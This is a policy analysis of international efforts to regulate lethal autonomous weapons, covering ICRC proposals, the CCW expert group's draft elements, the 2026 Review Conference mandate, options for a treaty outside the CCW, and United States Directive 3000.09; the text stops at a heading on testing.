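Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) reports that ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, already wanted a new CCW protocol to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, weapons that target people, and weapons that lack sufficient predictability, reliability or oversight. Brazil, Chile and Mexico wanted to prohibit weapons that are too complex for a person to understand or that leave nobody to hold responsible. Perrin's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* (2025) notes that a General Assembly resolution of December 2024 also mentioned the approach.

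Supporters disagree about which weapons the first tier should prohibit. Prohibiting only weapons that no army can lawfully use today would clarify the law without changing it much. A broader prohibition would also require armies to give up weapons that existing law sometimes allows.

### What the ICRC proposes

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends that states adopt two prohibitions. The first covers weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second covers weapons that apply force directly to people rather than to objects. A weapon that targets tanks would not fall under the second prohibition, even though it would kill their crews.

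In August 2026, the ICRC proposed treaty wording for the ban on targeting people. Under this wording, states could not develop or use a weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or one whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not put wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also expects the weapons to spread to armed groups, to criminals, and to police forces, which human rights law allows to use force only as a last resort.

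For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2022) recommends a combination of limits:

- on the type of target, for example by allowing only objects that are military by nature;
- on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can judge a specific attack;
- on the situation, for example by allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- on how people and the weapon interact, so that someone can supervise it and switch it off in time.

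The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. This is stricter than existing law, which also allows attacks on objects that are lawful targets only because of their use, such as a bus carrying soldiers.

### What the Group of Governmental Experts drafted

The expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons worked for more than two years on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version describes such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person sets the target parameters beforehand, or if it only damages objects.

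Before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, the chair recorded two understandings of this definition, according to the United Nations. The first is that a weapon's capability matters, not its designer's purpose or its primary function. The second concerns a "specific group of targets", such as one enemy formation that the attackers themselves identified. A weapon is autonomous if the attackers give it only a class of targets, such as "tanks", and it selects which ones to hit. By implication, a weapon they send against one particular formation is not autonomous.

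These understandings will be hard to apply together. A drone swarm that a brigade sends after a known group of tanks may fall outside the definition at launch. If the tanks scatter and the swarm starts searching for other tanks, it is doing what the definition describes, which it was already capable of doing at launch.

The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that:

- cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with humanitarian law for some other reason;
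- have effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances;
- attack civilians or civilian objects.

Humanitarian law already forbids all of this. The second prohibition resembles the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but it depends more on the circumstances, so an army might lawfully use a weapon at sea that it could not use in a city.

The rest of the draft, its second tier, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including through machine learning, and ensure that it can be deactivated or can disable itself. An officer who let a drone search four square kilometres for half an hour and strike at most twice could reasonably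 study the area beforehand. But the draft set no maximum, so another officer could let a drone search 400 square kilometres for ten hours.

It also did not require a person to approve each target. Reaching Critical Will reported that the chair had asked states in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. In September 2026, Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the elements as requiring constant direct control.

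The draft also asked states to test weapons in realistic simulations, train their users, reduce automation bias and conduct weapons reviews, including after significant modifications. Stop Killer Robots wanted to remove the word "significant", because it could let states skip reviews. The draft said that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and that states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report possible violations.

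### What states removed

Some of this was dropped or weakened in the last week of talks. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. An automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) records many of the requests delegations made on 3 September, the day before the deadline.

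| Earlier provision | What happened to it | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | The final report contains none of these terms | The United States preferred to delete the passage, and Israel agreed |
| States must take the rules into account in design and development | Removed | Russia, which called it redundant |
| "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use" | Apparently became "must not" | Russia, with some support from India |
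| States should not make, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Removed by the chair | Delegations he did not name |
| Human control should ensure compliance with all international law | Narrowed to humanitarian law | Russia and the United States were among those that weakened the text |
| Users should have due regard for ethical considerations | Removed | As above |

Russia said its change to the wording of the prohibitions was only stylistic. Norway accepted that the two versions meant more or less the same, but wanted the word "prohibited" because it made the two tiers clearer. Türkiye later listed these paragraphs among those that use "must", which suggests that Russia's wording was adopted.

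At the United Nations (2026) meeting, the chair explained why the paragraph on manufacture and transfer was dropped. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He therefore left the subject for any future negotiations. Germany, Austria and Brazil were among those that regretted the omission.

Russia and the United States sometimes disagreed. The United States objected to a sentence saying that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used", because some rules cover only particular weapons, such as mines, but Russia wanted to keep it. Russia also proposed adding a passage from 2019 on the risks of civilian casualties, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists.

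The restriction to targets that are military by nature was already missing from the July draft. The ICRC objected to its removal but considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch also considered the final report a sufficient basis for negotiations, as it still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

### The case for new law

Supporters of a treaty argue that an army cannot obey the law with a weapon whose behaviour it cannot predict. Switzerland asked how anyone could estimate civilian harm without anticipating a weapon's effects. Türkiye had objected earlier in the same meeting that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for any complex system, including a human operator. This is true, but Pakistan said it was not asking for absolute predictability. The question is how much uncertainty to accept. An artillery shell can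 miss, but an army can measure on a test range how far its shells usually land from the aiming point. An autonomous weapon can also hit the wrong kind of object several kilometres away, and its error rate will depend on what it encounters there.

A treaty would solve this problem only if it set a usable standard. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, predicted in Defense One (2021) that if states took up the ICRC's ideas, they would argue about what counts as "unpredictable". Five years later, states dealt with that argument by removing the word "predictability" from the report.

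The second argument is about accountability. Humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals. According to ThePrint, in den Bosch said some governments think this leaves gaps when a machine selects the target. For example, if a commander sends a well-tested drone to find rocket launchers and it kills a farmer on a combine harvester, a court might convict neither the commander nor the programmer. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, but the commander did not intend to attack a civilian and the programmer knew nothing about the mission.

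Opponents can reply that the same is true of many human errors, and that the state remains responsible. That is a good answer on compensation but a weaker one on punishment. A treaty could narrow the gap by giving officers specific duties, such as setting a maximum search area, because failure to set a limit is easier to prove than intent. Investigators would also need records of what the weapon did. The final report leaves out traceability, and Pakistan said it did not see how states could ensure accountability without it.

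The third argument is about dignity. AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing the moral line they had drawn in 2023 against machines that target people. Sceptics may answer that death by artillery is no more dignified, and that a machine that made fewer mistakes would save lives. But the objection is mainly that nobody has considered whether to spare the person, which applies even when the machine correctly identifies an enemy soldier. Existing law usually lets armies kill enemy soldiers without considering whether to spare them, so anyone who accepts the argument needs a new rule. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would provide one, but the experts' elements would not.

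### The case against it

Russia told the United Nations in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) partly supports Russia's position, since it says that existing rules already prohibit some autonomous weapons. But the ICRC also says that states disagree about which limits follow from those rules, and Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches".

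Russia's objection that a treaty is unnecessary is stronger against the September elements than against the ICRC's proposals. Some states removed the more demanding parts of the elements, and what remains mostly restates existing law. A treaty based on it would therefore add little except a common definition and some advice on control.

Another objection is that any definition will become outdated as technology changes. The experts tried to avoid this by defining the weapons by what they can do rather than by the technology inside them, and the December draft allowed for later changes. But a definition this broad also covers ship-mounted guns that navies have used for decades, which gives their owners a reason to ask for exceptions. China has favoured a much narrower definition. In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a SIPRI researcher wrote that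 states had yet to fully agree on a definition. The researcher also argued that governments were considering a range of options, not just a treaty or nothing.

### Whether anyone could detect cheating

Opponents can also argue that honest states would obey a treaty while others cheated. Cheating would be hard to detect because the most important limits, on where a weapon may search and for how long, are software settings that an officer enters before launch. An inspector who visited the depot the previous week would have learned nothing about these settings, and the weapon may destroy itself an hour after launch.

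Records would help more than inspections of the weapons. If the control station logged each mission's settings, investigators could compare the log with the time and place of a strike. At the September talks, a speaker from the University of Nottingham defined traceability in roughly this way, as recording and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Israel objected that the standard was unclear and said it did not see how the term related to humanitarian law. Even if the text had included traceability, the army that made the logs would have kept them. Türkiye also said for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

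All the checks in the December draft were national. States would review their own weapons, investigate their own incidents and exchange information voluntarily. By 3 September, the chair had shortened the paragraph on investigations to avoid "interfering in internal matters". The United Kingdom noticed that the shorter version left out the purpose of the internal mechanisms.

A treaty without inspectors could still be useful, because armies that intend to obey the law need to know what it is, and a ban can discourage manufacturers from advertising a product. The CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has no inspectors. Outsiders can also observe factories and exports more easily than software settings, because they involve contracts, shipments and sales brochures. The loss of the paragraph on manufacture and transfer therefore matters, although it covered only weapons that no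 army could use lawfully.

Violations of the ban on targeting people would also be partly visible. Witnesses can see a drone dive at a person but not whether a distant operator chose that person. UN investigators had this problem with the Kargu-2 drone in Libya.

### Three weapons under the proposals

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without an operator. It could be a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives at it, or a drone that attacks people who match a profile, such as adults carrying rifles.

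| Weapon | ICRC proposals | Experts' text |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence on a ship | Allowed at sea, under supervision; possibly restricted in a port | Allowed if the crew can anticipate and limit the effects |
| Munition that hunts radars | Allowed against military radars, within limits on time and area and away from civilians | Allowed against any radar that is a lawful target, with limits that the user sets |
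| Drone that attacks people | Banned everywhere | Allowed if it can comply with humanitarian law |

The gun on the ship is an easy case because its target, a missile, is military by nature, the gun covers only a small area around the ship, and the crew can switch it off. The proposals might lead to different results in a busy port, where fragments could hit ferries or houses. The ICRC's recommendation to use autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present could rule out the automatic mode there, while the experts' text would leave the captain to weigh the likely harm to civilians against the value of saving the ship.

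How the rules would treat the radar-hunting munition depends on its target. Suppose an air force uses the radar at a civilian airport to guide its fighters. The radar may be a lawful target because of its use, but it is not military by nature. The ICRC would not let an autonomous weapon attack it, since the fighters might leave while the munition was still in the air. The experts' text has no such rule, but the user would still have to anticipate the effects. If officers had already identified a particular group of radars and sent the munition against it, the munition might not meet the experts' definition.

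The proposals differ most over autonomous drones that attack people. The ICRC would ban such a drone because its target profile represents people, even if it were used in an empty desert with a supervisor ready to abort the attack. Under the experts' text, an army could defend using such a drone by arguing that every armed adult in a particular trench was an enemy soldier and that it had limited the drone to that trench for ten minutes.

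That argument fails if someone in the trench surrenders. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) quotes a group of ten states that doubted whether biometric markers could capture the body language of surrender, which varies between cultures. An engineer might train the drone to recognise raised hands or a dropped rifle, but it would also have to recognise a wounded man who can do neither. If it cannot do this reliably, existing law may already forbid its use in that trench. The ICRC's rule would settle the question before anyone built the drone, while the experts' text would leave the decision to the army that wants to use it.

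The final report is also narrower. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons too, but the experts' report refers only to humanitarian law. The report would therefore not cover a police force that flew the same drone over a protest in peacetime.

### Why decision-support systems mostly fall outside

An army could avoid nearly all of these rules by having its drones send an officer a picture of each target and wait for approval before attacking. The drones would then no longer select and engage targets without human intervention, so neither the ICRC's ban on targeting people nor the experts' limits on area and duration would apply. The officer could approve each picture in 20 seconds, as Israeli officers reportedly did with names in Gaza.

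Software that produces target lists is even further from the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it need not be connected to a weapon. The experts' measures against automation bias apply only to autonomous weapons, although an officer reviewing a list of suggested targets is at least as likely to trust the machine too much. The ICRC (2026) warns that the use of AI in targeting could erode existing legal limits, but the bans it proposes are on autonomous weapons.

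To cover these systems, a treaty would have to define genuine human approval. For example, it could specify how much time and information the officer needs, and whether they may approve a target before resolving a warning about it. Neither the experts' text nor the ICRC's proposed treaty wording includes such a definition.

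## Why have thirteen years of UN talks not produced a treaty?

Nearly 100 states support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating one, but they have pursued it in a forum where a single state can block any decision. Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules, and supporters have so far preferred to keep talking to them rather than write a treaty without them. In November 2026 this led to another compromise, under which experts will spend two years drafting a text without knowing whether it will be binding.

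### How the CCW works

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to deal with weapons that injure people excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention itself prohibits very little. Its rules are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 parties, and 111 states had joined the laser protocol by May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

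Supporters of a treaty often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons were in widespread use. The ICRC argues that states can and must do the same for autonomous weapons. But few armies depended on blinding lasers in 1995, while both sides in Ukraine already use drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

States at CCW meetings decide by consensus rather than by vote, so any one of them can block a new protocol or a meeting's agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who wrote that consensus had shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement".

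A good argument for consensus is that a weapons treaty achieves most when the states that have the weapons accept it. But a state that wins concessions does not have to join the treaty, so a government that wants no treaty can take part in the talks for years, weaken each draft and then decline to ratify the final text.

### From discussion to drafting

In 2013, CCW members asked their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and members then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

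In 2019, CCW members endorsed 11 guiding principles:

1. Humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons.
2. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
3. The way humans and machines interact should ensure that any use is lawful.
4. States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command.
5. States must conduct weapons reviews.
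6. They should consider safeguards against hacking, and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons.
7. Designers and armed forces should assess and reduce risks at every stage from design to deployment.
8. States should consider how the technology could help forces obey the law.
9. Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
10. Policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses.
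11. The CCW is an appropriate forum, since it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

None of these principles prohibits anything, and several restate existing duties. Opponents of a separate treaty can cite the last one when others propose moving the talks elsewhere.

Progress since then is easiest to see in the instructions that states have given the experts.

| Year | What states asked the experts to do |
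|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2021 wording comes from the United Nations (2022) and the 2023 wording from the United Nations (2025). The experts have moved from discussion to measures, then to parts of a text, and then to a whole text, but states have never told them to negotiate a treaty.

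Disputes over what the experts could discuss caused some of the delay. At one earlier session, Russia and the United States objected to references to human control as a critical issue, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. Russia also objected to saying that future work might develop aspects of a "normative and operational framework", meaning rules and ways to apply them.

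Procedure has caused further delay. At the annual meeting of CCW members in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the others restricted the participation of observers, such as campaign groups, so the members met informally, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Its president, from Uganda, had accepted the nomination on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. They still set dates for the experts' last two sessions and for the conference that would decide what came next.

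### The votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, so its votes show how states divide when none has a veto. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. A year later it adopted another by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. The 2025 resolution won 156 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots.

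The vote of 29 October 2026 was the most pointed, because the draft called on CCW members to start negotiating an instrument. The General Assembly's disarmament committee passed it by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China abstained, 日本時事新聞 reported.

These majorities have not produced a treaty, partly because states keep sending the issue back to the CCW. In 2024, some states worked to weaken that year's resolution. According to Stop Killer Robots (2024), their efforts kept the General Assembly from ordering negotiations itself and left formal work on an instrument in the CCW for the time being. The assembly urged the CCW to finish its work early, preferably by the end of 2025, but could not compel it to.

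States have also discussed the subject at UN meetings in New York, where the CCW's procedures do not apply. At one in May 2025, many states called for a treaty, and most of them wanted a strict prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

A vote for a resolution is also a weaker signal than a commitment to negotiate. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026, more than 70 states had taken this position, 66 of them CCW members (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Human Rights Watch put the total at 76 in September, less than half the number that voted for the October resolution.

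### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW holds a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The experts' mandate was ending, so members had to agree on a new one or let the talks lapse.

They arrived with three incompatible plans. The most ambitious came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which wanted a draft protocol within a year. A second proposal gave negotiators until 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding text and five years to work on it. 日本時事新聞 compared the plans with the eventual decision:

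| Plan | What experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of CCW members | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal for a protocol by 2028 | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

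States spent the opening session arguing about who could speak. Russia blocked the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia's complaint was mainly about the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

A Russian representative had said the previous Friday that the EU "continued to abuse its status as an observer". Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and wanted the whole observer segment to stop if any member reported a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected to the conditions, according to Løvold.

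Russia had made the same demands the week before at two CCW meetings on mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war, so the dispute may not have been a tactic against the autonomous weapons proposal. Both of those meetings ended without an agenda. Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the review conference either, and they could not formally review how the existing protocols were working.

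They did discuss autonomous weapons. On Tuesday, Pakistan told the others that they faced "one defining decision" that would determine the convention's credibility. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted 98 states in favour of a treaty. According to Jurist, the count includes states that were only open to negotiating one, so it is not directly comparable with the 76 in September.

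### The last night

The most detailed account of the bargaining is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, a Geneva group that wants a treaty, and some of his account of the closed meetings rests on what delegates reportedly said. The text shrank in stages:

1. Earlier in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
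2. By Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that was.
4. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
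5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft told experts to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both parts of the 2 a.m. text. Delegates said the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. It is less clear whether the United States would also have refused. It had argued for a non-binding text, but the 2 a.m. wording left the legal status open, and the American position was not tested once Russia had refused.

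The loss of "negotiate" matters less than the fight over it suggests, because experts who must agree on a text line by line will be negotiating, whatever their mandate calls it. The word would mainly have signalled that states intended to conclude an agreement. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" may have larger effects, because the experts could now complete their mandate with a text that only recommends good practice.

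### What states adopted

The mandate gives the Group of Governmental Experts two years to produce a text, which should specify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can implement that law. The experts will also consider whether states need to codify the law or develop it further. Their report will include recommendations on the text's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol, according to 日本時事新聞.

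The convention's members endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed in September and added one full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention. The experts will meet in Geneva from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. These ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700, so money does not limit the talks. Members will hear about progress in November 2027 and receive the report in 2028.

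A binding protocol would still need several approvals. The experts must adopt their report by consensus, so any one state can block a recommendation for a protocol. If the report does recommend one, members must agree to the protocol by consensus in 2028, and each government must then decide whether to ratify it. The laser protocol took nearly three years to enter into force after states adopted it. On a similar timetable, a protocol agreed in 2028 would bind its first members in about 2031.

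### Progress or delay

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". They pointed out that the need for consensus ruled out an immediate treaty mandate, according to Jurist. In its press release, the ministry said the mandate was to begin drafting an instrument "aimed at regulating" the weapons' use (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that it could also be seen as falling short, since Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026, AP reported.

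Campaigners were much harsher. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", though it saw the number of states that had spoken in favour of negotiations as a strong signal, according to 日本時事新聞.

The diplomats have a point about the mandate. Supporters got a deadline of 2028 instead of the 2031 date the United States proposed, and the options at least include a "binding protocol". But they gave up the commitment that would have made the deadline useful. The mandate will lead to a treaty only if Russia and the United States change their positions within two years or decide not to block one. The next American presidential election is unlikely to help in time, because the report is due before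 the winner takes office in January 2029.

Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil told AP that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". This is a concern even on the favourable reading of the talks, because armies may build the weapons into their plans while experts draft the text. Governments will find it harder to give up a weapon they have bought and trained with than one that exists only as a prototype.

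### Why Russia and the United States object

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding text would be best because states could revise it easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. According to 日本時事新聞, the United States also wrote that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had demonstrated a need for new legal limits.

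The American timetable weakens the argument that a non-binding text would be faster. The first version would have been ready at the end of 2029, a year or more after the proposed draft protocol. Ratifying the protocol would have used up much of that lead, but the American plan would still not have been clearly faster. A more convincing advantage is that a non-binding text is easy to revise. That also makes it easy to abandon, as happened when work on the American declaration on military AI stopped in 2025.

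In practice, quality and consensus have conflicted. The experts reached consensus in September 2026 partly by removing provisions that many states considered essential to a good text. A year before the conference, the United States had told them that states needed both and that it was confident they could achieve both, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

Russia repeated its view that existing law is enough. According to Jurist, it also cited its 2024 paper to the experts, in which it argued that they must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests within the consensus framework. Consensus is central to Russia's position because a rule that protects each state's defence interests also lets each state decide when those interests are at stake.

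Other states also have reservations. Lex International listed India and Israel with Russia and the United States as key opponents of negotiations, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons with no human involvement, but it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones. It also wanted the countries with advanced technology to help make them.

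### Treaties made without consensus

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, said before the conference that she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal restrictions there. She urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on those earlier treaties, as Løvold reported.

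Both treaties followed disappointing talks in the CCW. In 1996 its members restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them, so Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to write a treaty, which they finished in 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. Governments could also go through the General Assembly, which can set up a conference that decides by vote or adopt a treaty text itself.

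| Treaty | How states agreed it | What it achieved | Major states outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Separate talks led by Canada | Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines | China, India, Russia, United States |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Separate talks led by Norway | Members destroyed all the stocks they had declared | China, India, Russia, United States |
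| Arms trade, 2013 | General Assembly vote, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus | Common rules on arms exports | India, Russia, United States |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Conference under the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote | A complete ban for its members | All nuclear-armed states |

The arms trade treaty is perhaps the closest procedural parallel. Governments had negotiated a nearly complete text under a consensus rule, three states blocked it, and the General Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The CCW's experts don't have a treaty text yet. If they produce a strong draft by 2028 and one or two states block it, supporters could take it to the General Assembly, though a weak draft would be less worth taking there.

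These treaties have sometimes influenced countries that never joined. The United States was not a member of the treaty banning cluster bombs, but its last manufacturer of them, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because of the political environment. The treaties did not stop the United States from sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, or Russia from using both kinds of weapon there.

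Countries can also leave a treaty after joining it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. In March 2026, ThePrint cited these withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the autonomous weapons talks. The withdrawals suggest that a treaty without the main military powers is least likely to hold where the risk of war seems highest.

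### What a treaty without the main military powers would do

A treaty written outside the CCW could be much stricter than anything Russia or the United States would accept. It could include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, restore the requirement of predictability, and forbid members to make or export the prohibited weapons. If a company in a member state made cameras or guidance chips for a banned drone, its government might have to stop the sale of those parts, even when the buyer was not a member.

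A treaty would also have to set out what members may do alongside allies that haven't joined. Suppose a European country joins, and one of its officers works in a joint headquarters with Americans, who then launch a drone swarm that selects its own targets. The officer may have supplied the map or approved the airspace. The cluster munitions treaty lets members take part in operations with non-members that use those weapons, but members may not use them or expressly request their use when the choice of weapon is theirs. A similar clause would make it easier for NATO countries to join, but it would let them benefit from weapons they had renounced.

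The treaty would not bind the armies that are furthest ahead, including those of Russia, the United States and Israel. A country that feared one of them would give up weapons its enemy kept if it signed. 日本時事新聞 raised this objection from Japan's point of view. Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a protocol might restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'.

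This objection hardly applies to weapons so unpredictable that they might attack their owner's troops, but it is strong for drones that can attack infantry despite radio jamming. Reaching Critical Will replies that states faced the same choice over mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and decided not to settle for a partial ban just to keep the support of reluctant states. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that some governments changed their minds once they felt threatened.

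Mines are also easier to check than software settings, because a state can invite observers to watch it destroy its stockpile. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore probably produce fewer visible results in its first decade than the landmine treaty did, even if its members complied.

Supporters of a treaty could start drafting it outside the CCW in 2027 and still send delegates to the experts' sessions that year, although small foreign ministries might struggle to staff both. The protocol on mines remained in force alongside the ban, and it still binds some states that rejected the ban. It is uncertain how many states would join the drafting outside the CCW. The 163 states that voted in October asked for negotiations inside it, and some may have done so because they expected Russia or the United States to prevent those negotiations from starting.

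## What do United States rules require of its armed forces?

The United States opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, but its armed forces have had their own policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The directive allows them if their design leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", they pass realistic tests and, in many cases, senior officials approve them twice. It does not require a person to approve each attack. In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and a Senate committee voted to write much of it into law.

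### Which weapons the directive covers

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as one formation of tanks.

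The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer a missile over the last stretch of its flight. The category even includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch. The operator can't be sure that such a missile will pick the right target, so the directive relies on tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

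The two definitions overlap. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose operators always choose for it, fits the first definition because of its capability and the second because of its intended use. The directive goes by intended use, so a weapon that forces intend to use only semi-autonomously does not need senior review. At the UN talks in September 2026, the chair recorded the opposite understanding, that a weapon's capability is what counts. Just Security argued in July that the Pentagon's definitions need an update, though not an overhaul.

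The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, or systems that are not weapon systems. It would therefore not cover a program that selected which computers in an enemy's power grid to disable. It probably also does not cover most decision-support software, including the Maven system that American forces used to find targets in Iran.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

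The directive's glossary does not define this phrase. The requirement applies to a weapon's design, which officials check against the "planning and employment processes" that the forces envisage. A commander can therefore exercise judgement before launch by choosing the weapon, the area and the time.

The directive could let a commander send tested and approved munitions into an uninhabited forest to attack any tank they find, without anyone looking at each tank first. The same attack in a town might call for more human involvement, but the directive doesn't specify how much.

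United States rules require a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing, so a drone in this situation would have to stop if it had lost its radio link. Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the state of the system, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must also certify that operators have had suitable training.

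These conditions resemble the limits on area and duration in the UN experts' draft, and like that draft they include no maximum.

### Testing

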